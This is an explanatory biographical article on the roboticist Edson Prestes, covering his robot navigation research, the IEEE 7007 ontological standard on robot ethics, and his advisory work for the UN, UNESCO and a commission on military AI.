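# Edson Prestes: roboticist, author of ethics standards and adviser to the UN and UNESCO

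## Who is Edson Prestes, and what has he worked on as a roboticist?

Edson Prestes is a Brazilian roboticist. He is a full professor in the Institute of Informatics at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS) in Porto Alegre, where he leads the Phi Robotics Research Group. He has also worked on the ethics of artificial intelligence. He chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7007, a 2021 standard that defines ethical concepts for robots in formal logic, and he served on expert bodies of the United Nations and UNESCO.

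A robotics professor is a reasonable choice for such work, because roboticists already spend much of their time turning vague everyday ideas into definitions that a program can use. A robot that moves through a hospital can film patients, block a corridor or hurt someone. Its software can't apply a rule like "respect privacy" until somebody has defined what counts as private, what the robot may record and who is responsible for a breach.

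Both sides of his career involve the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body. Its Robotics and Automation Society (IEEE RAS) runs conferences and journals for roboticists. Its Standards Association (IEEE SA) approves and publishes technical standards, probably the best known being the Wi-Fi family. To start a standard, a sponsor, usually one of the IEEE's technical societies, asks IEEE SA to authorise a project. The project gets a number beginning with "P", and a working group of volunteers from companies, universities and public agencies writes the draft, often over several years. A wider group of interested people then votes on it. At least three quarters of them must return a ballot, and three quarters of those who vote yes or no must vote yes. The drafters answer objections and revise the text, and the "P" is removed once the IEEE SA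 board approves it.

Standards of this kind are soft law, a legal term for standards, guidelines and recommendations that guide conduct but are not legally binding. A standard gains force when a buyer writes it into a contract or a regulator refers to it. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also soft law, although governments adopted it.

### Education and the Phi group

Prestes earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the Federal University of Pará, in the Brazilian Amazon, in 1996. He then earned a master's (1999) and a doctorate (2003) at UFRGS, in southern Brazil. He became a professor there in 2005, according to *ICRA 2016*, a podcast interview on the site Robohub (Nash, 2016).

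Most of these details come from Prestes himself. He gives his degrees on his UFRGS page, and other profiles use nearly the same sentences. These include *Edson Prestes e Silva Júnior*, an entry in the Brazilian research register BrCris, and a profile by the Swedish research network ELLIIT for a 2026 focus period at Halmstad University. Because the wording is so similar, their agreement is weak confirmation. Still, there is no particular reason to doubt the dates, and his early papers fit them.

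He also holds a productivity fellowship from CNPq, Brazil's national research council. The fellowship is a personal grant, and in Brazil it is as much a mark of standing as a source of money. CNPq pays it monthly to established researchers whom committees of their peers rank highly on their publications, supervision of students and similar work.

The Phi group is one of two laboratories in a larger unit at the institute. UFRGS's *Intelligent Robotics and Artificial Vision* lists seven researchers in that unit, including Prestes, and many subjects, including motion planning, mapping, underwater robots, humanitarian uses of robotics and ontologies (formal lists of the concepts in a field and the relations between them). Two of the seven, Mariana Kolberg and Renan Maffei, co-wrote many of his later robotics papers.

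Much of the group's recent work concerns indoor robots. Jaci is an autonomous robot for disinfecting hospitals. According to the project description at UFRGS, this task combines self-location, mapping, trajectory planning and exploration. A related 2022 paper, with eleven authors, describes a way to direct the disinfection using a map of ultraviolet exposure that changes as the robot works. Another project aims to build maps that stay usable over long periods as the rooms change, and that record what things are as well as where they are. The news pages of the Phi Robotics Research Lab also report three robots under development with a company called INSTOR in 2021, and a master's student's work with the University of Oslo in 2025 on a mobile manipulator (a wheeled robot with an arm).

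### Exploring without getting stuck

Rankless' *Edson Prestes*, a profile that draws on the open bibliographic database OpenAlex, classifies 29 of his 70 papers under localisation, 21 under path planning and 12 under ontologies. His work on path planning dates back to his doctoral years.

Programmers often steer a robot by giving every free point on its map a height, low at the goal and high at the obstacles, and having the robot always move downhill. This can fail when the heights come from simply adding a pull towards the goal to a push away from each obstacle. If a U-shaped wall stands between the robot and the goal, the pull and the push cancel somewhere inside the U. That point is a local minimum, where every direction leads up, so the robot stops short of its goal.

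Harmonic functions are a way to build a landscape that has no hollows. Steven LaValle's textbook on planning, in the section *Harmonic potential functions*, gives the condition that the height φ must meet at every free point, known as Laplace's equation:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial y^2} = 0$$

Here x and y are the coordinates of a robot on a floor. For a robot that moves in more dimensions, the equation has one such term for each. The equation requires the curvatures of the landscape along the axes to add up to zero, so if the ground curves upward along one axis, it must curve downward along another. The landscape therefore can't contain a bowl, which curves upward along both axes.

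The same point is easier to see on a grid, which is how a computer usually solves the equation. There the condition becomes an average over the four neighbouring cells:

$$\phi(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[\phi(x+1,y)+\phi(x-1,y)+\phi(x,y+1)+\phi(x,y-1)\right]$$

A cell whose value is the average of its four neighbours' values cannot be lower than all of them. The lowest and highest values must therefore lie on the boundary, where the programmer sets them, typically to 1 for obstacles and 0 for the goal. In a corridor five steps long with a wall at one end and the goal at the other, the values in between are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the robot moves from higher values to lower ones.

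Harmonic functions were already in use in robotics when Prestes took them up. Kim and Khosla (1992), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions*, had used them to steer a simulated mobile robot and a simulated three-jointed arm without local minima, even in clutter. Prestes e Silva, Engel and colleagues (2002), in *Exploration method using harmonic functions*, applied them to a robot exploring a place it has no map of. (Prestes signed his early work with his full surname, Prestes e Silva.) He was the first of four authors and finished his doctorate a year later, so this is the part of his robotics work that is easiest to credit to him personally.

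The method suits exploration well. If the program holds known obstacles at 1 and the edge of the mapped area at 0, the robot moves downhill towards unmapped space, so nobody has to choose a destination. As its sensors fill in the map, the edge moves, the program recomputes the heights, and the robot continues. In an enclosed space, the procedure ends on its own once no edge is left. The whole boundary is then at 1, so the only solution is a flat landscape at 1, with no slope for the robot to follow.

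The guarantee covers only hollows, so a harmonic landscape can still have saddle points, where the ground is level but a small nudge gets the robot moving again. Slopes far from the goal can also be so slight that they are lost in rounding errors, and a large map takes many rounds of averaging to solve.

### Working out where the robot is

All of this assumes that the robot's position on the map is known. Localisation is the problem of finding that position, and the hard version, global localisation, starts with no estimate at all. Prestes has published on it since at least 2008. One 2021 paper deals with the "kidnapped robot" problem, in which someone picks up a robot and sets it down elsewhere without its software registering the move.

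The most ambitious use of the approach is in a paper on drones. A drone that loses its satellite navigation signal can still work out where it is by matching its camera's view of the ground to satellite photographs, which exist for most places. The usual method is Monte Carlo localisation. The program scatters many guesses over the satellite image, each with a position and a heading. It compares the camera's view with the view expected from each guess, drops the poor matches and multiplies the good ones. Then it shifts the remaining guesses by the distance the drone has flown and compares again, until they gather in one place.

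The method depends on this comparison, which specialists call the measurement model. Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel works badly because the camera and satellite took them on different days, in different light and perhaps in different seasons. In *A novel measurement model based on abBRIEF for global localization*, Mantelli, Pittol and colleagues (2019) proposed a comparison that uses abBRIEF, a variant of an existing image descriptor called BRIEF. BRIEF takes pairs of points in a picture and records which point in each pair is brighter, producing a string of ones and zeros. The program can compare two such strings very quickly by counting the places where they differ, which matters because it has thousands of guesses to check.

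Prestes is the seventh of eight authors on that paper, behind Mathias Mantelli and several other members of the group, so it is fair to call it work from his laboratory but not his method. The group continued to work on the problem. The publication list at UFRGS includes a 2023 conference paper, also co-written by Prestes, on locating a drone over satellite images from the proximity of buildings.

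### The landmine challenge

From 2014 to 2017, Prestes helped run the Humanitarian Robotics and Automation Technology Challenge, a yearly landmine detection contest at ICRA, the main conference of IEEE RAS. The society's special interest group on humanitarian technology (RAS–SIGHT) set up the contest. To make the case for it, the group's call for entries pointed to the cost and danger of demining, with UN Mine Action Service figures showing that clearing a mine cost $300 to $1,000 and that one person was killed and two injured for every 5,000 mines cleared.

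Teams wrote software for an existing robot rather than building their own. They tried the software in a simulator and then tested it remotely on the real machine, and the organisers eliminated some teams after each phase. According to ICRA 2014's *Robot Challenges* (2014), the criteria for the first edition were fast and complete coverage of the field and correct sorting of metal objects into mines and harmless scrap. The task is close to the exploration problem in Prestes's early papers, with an added penalty for driving over mines.

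The robot was in Coimbra, Portugal, for the first three editions, while the conference met in Hong Kong, Seattle and Stockholm. It was a Husky, a four-wheeled vehicle from the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics. Researchers at the University of Coimbra had given it satellite positioning, stereo cameras, a laser and an arm that carried a metal detector and ground-penetrating radar (Ackerman, *Husky Robot Takes On Landmine Detection*). Thirteen teams from six countries entered in 2014, according to Clearpath Robotics. Two years later there were nine entries from five countries, and an Indian team, Autobots, beat three other finalists (*IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*, 2016).

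The 2017 edition used a cheaper robot, now based in Porto Alegre. A laboratory at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul (PUCRS) supplied the hardware, which LSA-PUCRS's *Project description* lists as a Pioneer P3-AT, a common research robot, with a two-coil metal detector. Three teams, from India, Singapore and Turkey, reached the final, but none won. Tee and van der Kooij (2017) reported in *The ICRA 2017 Robot Challenges* that no finalist correctly detected more than half of the mines, as the rules required for a win.

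That result is hard to compare with earlier years because the robot, the sensors and the terrain had all changed. Still, it fell far short of what the organisers wanted. One of them, Raj Madhavan, had initially hoped that several years of contests would produce an affordable system for use around the world, but a demining robot that misses half the mines doesn't make a field safe to walk across. The contest did allow teams without a robot, or the money to buy one, to test their ideas on real hardware in another country.

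Prestes's role is better documented here than in much of his group work. Clearpath named him as one of four organisers in 2014. The 2016 IEEE RAS–SIGHT page lists only two organisers, Prestes and Lino Marques of Coimbra, with five other UFRGS researchers on the committee. In 2017 he was an organiser with Madhavan and Alexandre Amory of PUCRS.

### A textbook prize and a nominator's prize

In 2015 the textbook *Robótica Móvel* ("Mobile Robotics"), which Prestes edited with University of São Paulo professors Roseli Romero, Fernando Osório and Denis Wolf, won a Jabuti, Brazil's best-known book award. His own page lists the book as a winner in the category for engineering, technology and informatics. It came second, but Casatti (2015), in *Robótica móvel*, a University of São Paulo press text, explains that the three highest-scoring books in each category all counted as winners that year. The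 book has 17 chapters by 35 authors, introduces newcomers to the field, and surveys research in Brazil and abroad. Romero said it took four years to put together, and Wolf said the prize belonged to all the chapter authors.

Prestes also lists a "2025 Vinfuture Award 'Top Nominator'" on his page. This distinction is for nominating other people's work, and he did not win a VinFuture prize himself. VinFuture is a Vietnamese foundation that gives large annual prizes for science and technology, including a grand prize of $3 million. It relies on volunteers to propose candidates, and counted 14,772 of these volunteers for the 2025 season (VinFuture, 2025). A separate programme thanks the most useful nominators. VOV World (2025) reported that the programme would pick five of them and pay for them to attend the award ceremony and meet the laureates.

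## What standards did he help to write, and how do they work?

Prestes was an officer of the working groups that developed two published IEEE standards, IEEE 1872-2015 and IEEE 7007-2021. Both are ontologies, which work like dictionaries that a program can reason with. An ontology lists the kinds of thing in a field, such as robots and plans, and the relations between them. It also contains axioms, which are logical statements that fix how the concepts relate and so rule out wrong interpretations.

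Prestes, Sánchez-Pi and Martinez (2025), in *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding*, give a small example from IEEE 7007. An agent is anything that can act on its own and change its surroundings. Robots are agents, and so are people. An agent applies a plan, the plan consists of one or more actions, and the plan must satisfy norms. A plan can be as simple as turning left whenever there is an obstacle on the right. In logical notation, the statement that every robot is an agent looks like this:

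$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{Robot}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Agent}(x))$$

In words, for every x, if x is a robot, then x is an agent. Suppose someone enters the fact that Jaci, the hospital disinfection machine from Prestes's laboratory, is a robot. The program can then work out that Jaci is an agent and that any plan Jaci applies must satisfy norms. The arrow points only one way, so the program won't conclude that a nurse, who is also an agent, is a robot.

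Defining even seemingly obvious terms is useful when people or machines use one word in two ways. If one company's software uses "position" for a point on the floor, and another's uses it for both the point and the direction the robot is facing, their robots can exchange data perfectly and still collide.

### A shared vocabulary for robots

IEEE RAS began work on ontologies in 2010, and the first result was IEEE 1872-2015. Its main part is a core ontology called CORA, which defines the most general concepts in robotics and automation. Several smaller ontologies support it. IEEE describes the standard as a reference for how robots represent knowledge and how robots and people communicate it. *Three New IEEE Robotics and Automation Society Standards Working Groups* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) lists four RAS standards as published by March 2023, and three of them are ontologies.

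Prestes was vice-chair of the 1872 group, which won an IEEE SA Emerging Technology Award in 2015. His UFRGS page also quotes the US government's 2016 AI research plan, which cited the standard as an example of those relevant to AI because it gives people and machines a common set of terms. The citation doesn't commit anyone to using the standard.

The 2015 text is now "inactive-reserved", the status IEEE gives a standard that nobody has revised within ten years. IEEE authorised a revision on 10 September 2025, with William Harrison as chair of the working group.

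### How IEEE 7007 came about

In 2016 the IEEE set up a Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. Its main publication was *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of recommendations for people who build such systems. Prestes lists himself as a member of the initiative and of the team that produced the document, but he doesn't identify any part of it as his own.

The initiative also led to the IEEE 7000 series of ethics standards. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, count six published standards from it. Besides IEEE 7007, these cover ethical concerns during design, transparency, data privacy, employers' use of data and effects on well-being. A 2024 standard on machines that imitate empathy, listed in IEEE's *PARs Under Development*, has since joined the series.

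IEEE 7007 is unusual in this family because it mostly establishes terminology. Winfield and Studley distinguish standards of this kind from those that set requirements, tests or procedures, which a product can meet or fail, so a company can use IEEE 7007's concepts correctly and still build a robot that behaves badly.

According to IEEE (2021), the project was authorised on 18 May 2017, and the IEEE SA board approved the standard on 23 September 2021. It was published on 12 November 2021. Prestes chaired the working group. IEEE RAS, in *RAS Standard receives IEEE-SA Emerging Technology Award!*, also names Sandro Fiorini as vice-chair, Michael Houghtaling and Babita Ramlal as technical editors, and Paulo Gonçalves as secretary. The members included lawyers as well as engineers. Because the subject was complex, they developed their own drafting method, which used repeated short rounds of revision.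 The method also suits groups whose members live far apart, as theirs did.

The group won the Emerging Technology Award in 2021 "for developing an innovative ontological standard on the ethics of artificial intelligence". Both awards went to whole working groups and came from the IEEE, which also publishes the standards, so they are better evidence of standing within the IEEE than of use outside it.

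On his page, Prestes lists other IEEE roles closely related to this work. They include vice-chair of the IEEE RAS standing committee for standards, which is responsible for IEEE 7007, and associate vice-president of the society's Industry Activities Board. He also founded and formerly chaired the society's South Brazil chapter, and is a senior member of IEEE RAS and IEEE SA. He lists a committee seat and the title of South American ambassador for IEEE TechEthics, a programme on the ethics of technology. He gives no dates for most of these roles, so it is hard to tell which he held while the group was drafting IEEE 7007.

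### What is in it

*Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest account of the standard, and Prestes is the last of its eleven listed authors. The standard starts with a small set of top-level concepts on which the rest depends. These separate physical things, such as objects, agents and events, from abstract ones, such as plans and methods. Four ontologies then cover the ethical subject matter. Each term has an English definition and axioms in Common Logic Interchange Format, a way of writing logical formulas that software can read.

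In the ontology, a norm describes how an agent should or shouldn't act. An ethical theory, such as one based on duties or on consequences, supplies norms and limits the plans an agent may choose from. Little is required to count as following a theory. An industrial robot that stops whenever it detects movement in its work area follows a duty-based ethics, because its designers built the duty into the code. The ontology also has a category for ethical dilemmas, where two norms conflict or no available choice is clearly acceptable. It can represent norms but doesn't supply any, and it doesn't rank ethical theories.

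**Data privacy and protection.** Personal data is any record about a person. Consent links the person, the data and the party receiving it. In one published example, John agrees to send Hospital X a PDF of his medical record as part of his admission. To extend that example, suppose a hospital robot then forwards the PDF to an insurer. A program can find that John consented to the hospital receiving the record, but not the insurer. It doesn't determine whether the transfer broke the law. According to the standard, privacy law varies from place to place and users have to keep up with it themselves.

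The transparency and accountability ontology defines what goes into an explanation. For example, if a head nurse asks a delivery robot why a patient's medicine didn't arrive, the robot's software selects an explanation plan, which determines what to explain and how to phrase it for the nurse. The explanation can draw on the robot's own data (another nurse cancelled the order), facts about the outside world (the medicine was out of stock), and records of where the information came from, such as inventory files.

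**Ethical violation management.** This one covers what happens after something goes wrong, from detecting the violation to deciding who has to answer for it.

Developers who use the standard have to add their own norms. Houghtaling and colleagues show how with a robot assistant that advises emergency teams during floods. One of its rules forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area. Paraphrased in logical notation, with a for an area, e for an evacuation and n for the prohibition, it comes to this:

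$$\mathrm{Unsafe}(a) \land \mathrm{Destination}(e,a) \land \mathrm{Constrains}(n,e) \rightarrow \mathrm{Activated}(n) \land \mathrm{Disabled}(e)$$

If the evacuation leads to an unsafe area and the prohibition applies to that evacuation, the prohibition becomes active and the software disables the evacuation. A second rule requires the team to send emergency services to any area at high risk of flooding.

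### From a missed dose to a responsible party

The authors' running example for violations is a care robot that fails to give its user a medicine on time. Prestes, Houghtaling and colleagues (2021), in *The first global ontological standard for ethically driven robotics and automation systems*, add the step of keeping a record. Put together, the process runs like this:

1. The relevant norm is non-maleficence, the medical duty to do no harm.
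2. A human operator notices the missed dose and judges it a norm violation, meaning an action that fails to conform to a rule of behaviour relevant to the agent's situation. The operator is acting as an "ethical behaviour monitor". Another machine, or a component of the robot itself, could do the same job.
3. The monitor can store the violation in an incident record.
4. The violation sets off a responsibility ascription, in which a person or agency with the authority to do so decides who is answerable. Here they choose the company that designed the robot.
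5. They have to justify the choice with facts about causes, roles and obligations. In the example, a wrongly assembled component made the robot malfunction.

Most of the difficult judgements happen outside the ontology. A badly assembled part could as easily be the factory's fault as the designer's, and the people who delivered and configured the robot might share responsibility, according to the paper. Whether there was a violation at all is also open to argument. In another of the paper's examples, a dose also goes untaken, but because a care robot respects an elderly person's autonomy and accepts their refusal. The ontology can make investigators record which norm they applied, what they think caused the failure and why they blamed someone, so that others can check each step.

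### Why a robot acting alone is never responsible

The standard sets much firmer rules for the robots themselves. An autonomous system that acts alone can't bear responsibility for violating any norm. A system in a team directed by humans can share responsibility, but only for certain ethical violations that its own action caused. No system can bear responsibility for breaking a legal norm, even as part of a team.

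Houghtaling and colleagues give a legal and an ethical reason. Robots have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or punish them. Companies have it, but they act through the people who work for them, while a robot operating on its own doesn't act through anyone. The ethical reason is that a robot can't tell right from wrong and no sanction would affect it. Since people design, build and deploy these systems, they argue, the harm can always be attributed to a person or an existing legal body.

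The legal reason describes present law accurately, though a legislature could change that law. The ethical reason is inconsistent with the exception for teams, because it is hard to see how a robot that lacks the moral understanding to be responsible alone would gain it by joining a human team. Shared responsibility may be meant only to record that the robot's action was part of the cause, though the standard already has a separate concept for that.

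Still, the rule usefully prevents a manufacturer from blaming only the robot in an incident record, but it can't guarantee that the person held responsible is chosen fairly. When a robot does something nobody foresaw, everyone involved may have taken reasonable care, and the ontology includes no way to decide which of them should answer for the result.

### Has anyone used it?

The clearest documented use of IEEE 7007 is in diplomacy. On 1 March 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Brazil submitted a working paper to the UN's group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons. In it, Brazil proposed the standard as a building block for confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to reduce mutual suspicion, such as exchanging information about their weapons. Brazil submitted a paper with nearly the same title in 2025, which appears in Reaching Critical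 Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. A common vocabulary could plausibly help, because states can't compare their assurances about "autonomy" if they mean different things by it.

In *Beyond Industry*, Prestes and Houghtaling (2025) wrote that people had promoted and cited the standard well outside the usual settings for technical standards, and the paper's subtitle refers to its influence on geopolitics. Brazil's papers show that one government took the standard seriously enough to propose it twice, but not that it changed the talks.

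Much less is recorded about the standard's use in engineering. There seems to be no public account of a commercial robot that runs on it or of a regulator that requires it. Two years after its approval, Houghtaling and colleagues still expected better validation to come later, as developers built applications. Their flood assistant was an illustration, not a deployed machine.

One technical obstacle is that the axioms of IEEE 7007 are written in a richer logic than OWL, the language most engineers who work with ontologies use. OWL limits what can be expressed so that a program can always finish its reasoning. Only some of the axioms have exact equivalents in OWL, so the existing translation is approximate.

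### Written rules and systems that learn

Hand-written logic may not suit robots that learn from data. The flood rule works only once the robot has classified an area as unsafe. Many robots do this with a neural network that interprets camera images, and the rule applies to the network's output whether it is right or wrong. The ontology also describes agents as choosing from a repertoire of plans, but a robot whose network turns images directly into movements may have no list of plans to inspect.

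In the 2025 note, Prestes and colleagues point out that neural networks store knowledge in a form that is hard to interpret. They also warn that a ban on behaviours written explicitly into a system would miss behaviours that emerge from simpler ones, as when simulated ants that each follow their own rules start to act like a colony. A swarm of surveillance drones could raise the same problem.

The best defence of IEEE 7007 is that it describes behaviour and leaves open how to produce it. The ethical behaviour monitor can be outside the robot, so it can compare the robot's actions with a norm without inspecting its neural network. This defence is reasonable for investigations after an accident but less convincing for prevention, because a monitor that must stop a bad action in time also has to interpret the scene, and may well need a neural network of its own.

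Work on legal compliance has divided the task in a similar way. In *Automated regulatory compliance for AI systems in the security domain*, Sabaliauskaite, Paskauskas and colleagues (2026) built an ontology of obligations under EU law and defence rules, and used it to work out which requirements apply to the components of an AI system for detecting espionage. Such a check concerns how people specify and document a system more than what its model has learned. Of the paper's four reviewers, one approved it and three approved it with reservations. The EU's definition of AI, which the paper quotes, allows for systems whose behaviour changes after deployment, and a check at the design stage can't cover later changes.

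In 2021 Prestes and colleagues expected people to use IEEE 7007 in running code, and also to teach ethical design, train officials and institutions, and supply definitions for public policy. The 2025 note explains why definitions matter to legislators. A law meant for systems that learn, but written to cover "AI", would also apply to expert systems, which follow rules that a human wrote in advance. If two countries define AI differently, a product may count as AI in only one of them, which makes trade between them harder.

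This case is stronger than the one for ethical robots, and it fits the diplomatic use better. But it makes less use of the formal logic that distinguishes IEEE 7007, since a class or a committee can get most of the benefit from the English definitions. Prestes and his co-authors acknowledge that both standards contain a fairly small set of generic terms, and that a field such as military AI needs its own further ontologies.

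### P7007.1 and P1955

Prestes's working group is now extending the standard to cover risk. The new project, P7007.1, is meant to define and classify the risks of AI systems, including software unrelated to robots, so that people can identify possible harms and their sources before, during and after deployment. All its definitions must agree with IEEE 7007. As of November 2026, IEEE still listed P7007.1 as a current project and Prestes as the group's chair.

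P1955 is about how 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, could support robots in disaster recovery, health care and industry. It is meant to set out what these robots need from a network, including wireless links, sensing and positioning, and how those needs affect the network's design. In June 2024 an IEEE committee recommended approving the project until December 2028, according to IEEE SA's *New Standards Committee (NesCom) Draft Meeting Minutes* (2024). The IEEE's Communications Society sponsors the project, and IEEE's *Standard for 6G Empowering Robotics* names Mona Ghassemian as chair. Neither document mentions Prestes, so there is no basis for crediting him with a particular role.

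## What did he do for the UN, UNESCO and other international bodies?

Since 2018 Prestes has sat on several international expert bodies that advise governments on AI and digital technology. He served as an individual expert, not as a delegate of Brazil, and had no power to make rules. Most of these memberships have ended, though his UFRGS page lists nearly all of them without end dates. A biography by HCSS, a Dutch think tank, calls him a "former member" of the UN panel and the UNESCO drafting group.

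| Body | His role | Period | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation | Member | 2018–2019 | Ended |
| UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG) | Member | From March 2020, for 24 months | Ended |
| World Economic Forum council on the future of AI | Member | 2023–2024 | Later membership unconfirmed |
| Global Commission on military AI (GC REAIM) | Expert adviser | 2024–2025 | Ended |
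| UNESCO AI Ethics Experts Without Borders | Member | From 2024 | No end date given |

### The High-level Panel

In July 2018, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set up the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation to propose ways for governments, companies, researchers and civil society to work together on digital technology. He invited Prestes to join. The philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, co-chaired the panel. According to the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, the other 18 members included Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, the economist Jean Tirole, and ministers from Botswana, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. Prestes was one of two Latin Americans and seems to have been the only roboticist.

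The Panel had nine months to report. Its mandate, reproduced in EuroDIG's *Terms of Reference of the Panel*, also required it to respect existing UN structures and the prerogatives of states and industry, so it was unlikely to propose a powerful new regulator. Members met in New York, Geneva and Helsinki, held monthly online town halls and received more than 100 written contributions.

They delivered *The Age of Digital Interdependence* on 10 June 2019. Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* reproduces its five sets of recommendations in full. In brief, they are:

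1. **Inclusion.** Every adult should have affordable access to digital networks, and to financial and health services delivered through them, by 2030. A broad alliance should build a platform for sharing digital public goods, such as open software and data.
2. **Capacity.** Regional and global help desks should help governments and others understand digital issues.
3. **Human rights.** The UN should review how existing human rights law applies to new technology, and social media companies should respond to concerns about abuses.
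4. **Trust and security.** Countries and companies should develop a global commitment on digital security.
5. **Cooperation.** The Secretary-General should open consultations on new arrangements for digital cooperation, with a commitment to shared principles as a goal for 2020.

The third set includes a passage on AI that is close to Prestes's field. The Panel wanted people to be able to explain the decisions of autonomous systems and to remain accountable for those systems. It called for audits and certification to check them against engineering and ethical standards, and it opposed delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. Prestes was chairing the IEEE 7007 group at the time, so he may well have influenced this passage. But the Panel issued its recommendations collectively, and the public accounts of its work don't record who proposed what.

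### From the Panel to the Global Digital Compact

More than 100 states and organisations responded to the report, and volunteers discussed the proposals in eight roundtables. Guterres then published his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation on 11 June 2020. It kept the report's 2030 date for universal internet access, the idea of digital public goods and the call for cooperation on AI. Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and an Indian technology group had already acted on the digital public goods proposal in 2019 by founding the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which helps countries find and share open software and data.

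The global commitment took much longer than the Panel had hoped. Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact in 2021, and governments adopted it in September 2024 at the UN's Summit of the Future. It covers many of the same topics as the Panel's report, including access, human rights online and AI, and it isn't legally binding either.

The Compact also committed governments to create an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance, and the General Assembly set up both in August 2025. A later UN advisory group on AI, to which Prestes did not belong, influenced the creation of these two bodies more than the 2019 report did. The High-level Panel helped to start a process that led to the Compact, but the Compact came five years after the report and had many other contributors. On his page, Prestes takes pride in the impact of "the recommendations we elaborated",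 and this claim is fair for the 2020 Roadmap.

### Drafting UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, decided in November 2019 to prepare a global text on AI ethics. A month later Prestes spoke at its regional AI forum in Brazil, on a panel about international cooperation. UNESCO's programme listed him as a member of the High-level Panel and a representative of the IEEE. On 11 March 2020 Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's director-general, invited him to join the AHEG, the group that would write the first draft.

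The AHEG had 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions. Its members elected Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher, as chair, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. Amandeep Singh Gill, who had co-led the secretariat of the High-level Panel, was also a member.

UNESCO had chosen to make the planned text a recommendation, which is soft law, though IEEE RAS's *Member in the News*, a notice of Prestes's appointment, described it as an international law. The experts wrote a first version in six weeks, working online because of the pandemic. They revised it after a public consultation from June to August 2020, and UNESCO sent the result to governments that September.

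UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) describes in detail what happened after governments took over the draft. Forty-eight member states sent comments, which UNESCO staff worked into the text. Formal negotiations opened in April 2021, but the first week covered only a small part of the draft. Delegates therefore held another 12 days of talks, totalling more than 40 hours, on over 300 amendments, and finished in June.

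Some of the changes were substantive. Delegates removed the word "rights" from the draft's descriptions of access to information and of being told about algorithmic processing, but kept it for privacy. They also kept a sentence opposing legal personality for AI systems, despite a reservation from Japan, which didn't want to close off a debate that might matter later. That sentence is close to the position in IEEE 7007 that a robot acting alone can't bear responsibility.

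Another dispute was over whether the text covered technological systems or "socio-technological" ones, which include the people and institutions around the machine. Delegates settled it by deleting the word "technical" and referring to "AI systems", so that the text would cover as much as possible. This outcome fits poorly with Prestes's years of arguing for exact definitions. He and colleagues later acknowledged that drafters sometimes choose vague terms on purpose to leave room for future technology, but they still argued against doing so in regulation.

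UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. Prestes wrote on his page that he was proud to have helped craft it. UNESCO credits the draft to the AHEG as a whole and doesn't identify his passages. Diplomats also did a great deal of work on the adopted text.

### What it asks of states, and what they have done

The Recommendation sets out values and principles, such as human dignity, fairness, privacy and human oversight, and applies them to 11 policy areas, including education, health and data. It recommends that states assess the ethical impact of AI systems, protect whistle-blowers and tell people when an algorithm has informed a decision about them. It also says AI should not be used for mass surveillance or social scoring, in which an authority rates citizens on their behaviour.

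A state can ignore all this without breaking a treaty. UNESCO's constitution requires members to put each recommendation before their competent national authorities within a year and to report on what they have done, but not to pass a law. During the negotiation, delegates added the phrase "interested Member States" to the passage on impact assessment, which confirmed that UNESCO would help only governments that wanted help.

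UNESCO's main tool since then has been a readiness assessment, a long questionnaire about a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. Dozens of countries have started or completed one. Chile, an early case, went through the assessment, then updated its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to its congress in 2024. A government can learn from an assessment where it falls short, but it still has to act on the findings. The Recommendation's effect is also difficult to separate from that of the EU's AI Act, the OECD's principles and domestic politics, which all encourage similar policies.

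Coverage is also incomplete. The United States wasn't a UNESCO member in 2021 and followed the negotiation as an observer. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

In 2024 UNESCO invited Prestes to join AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, a network that matches governments with specialists who can help them carry out the Recommendation. Only Prestes himself has described his membership, and he doesn't name any government he has advised through the network.

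### Military AI: adviser, not commissioner

In 2024 the Dutch foreign ministry invited Prestes to join the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Dutch government had launched the Commission at a 2023 summit in The Hague to connect the many separate debates about military AI and to recommend policies to states, armed forces and industry. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) ran its secretariat.

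*Responsible by Design* (2025), GC REAIM's final report, lists Prestes as one of 31 people in a separate Expert Advisory Group. Several biographies call him a member of the Commission, but he isn't among the 17 commissioners listed with the chair, the former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun. Only the chair and commissioners are responsible for the report's conclusions, which don't necessarily reflect the experts' views.

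The confusion is understandable, because others use "member" loosely. UNODA's *Responsible by Design*, an account of the report's presentation at the UN, calls both a commissioner and an expert "GC members". Prestes's own page also uses "Member" in its list of posts, but further down it correctly places him in the advisory group.

His documented contribution is the 2025 note on definitions, the first of 19 policy notes by the experts, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM Expert Policy Note Series*. The note includes a small model that links each military task to its goals, its legal requirements, the level of command and at least one agent who performs it. Several agents can be responsible for the outcome. The model could help investigators ask who was responsible for a drone's surveillance mission, for example, but they would still have to work out the answer.

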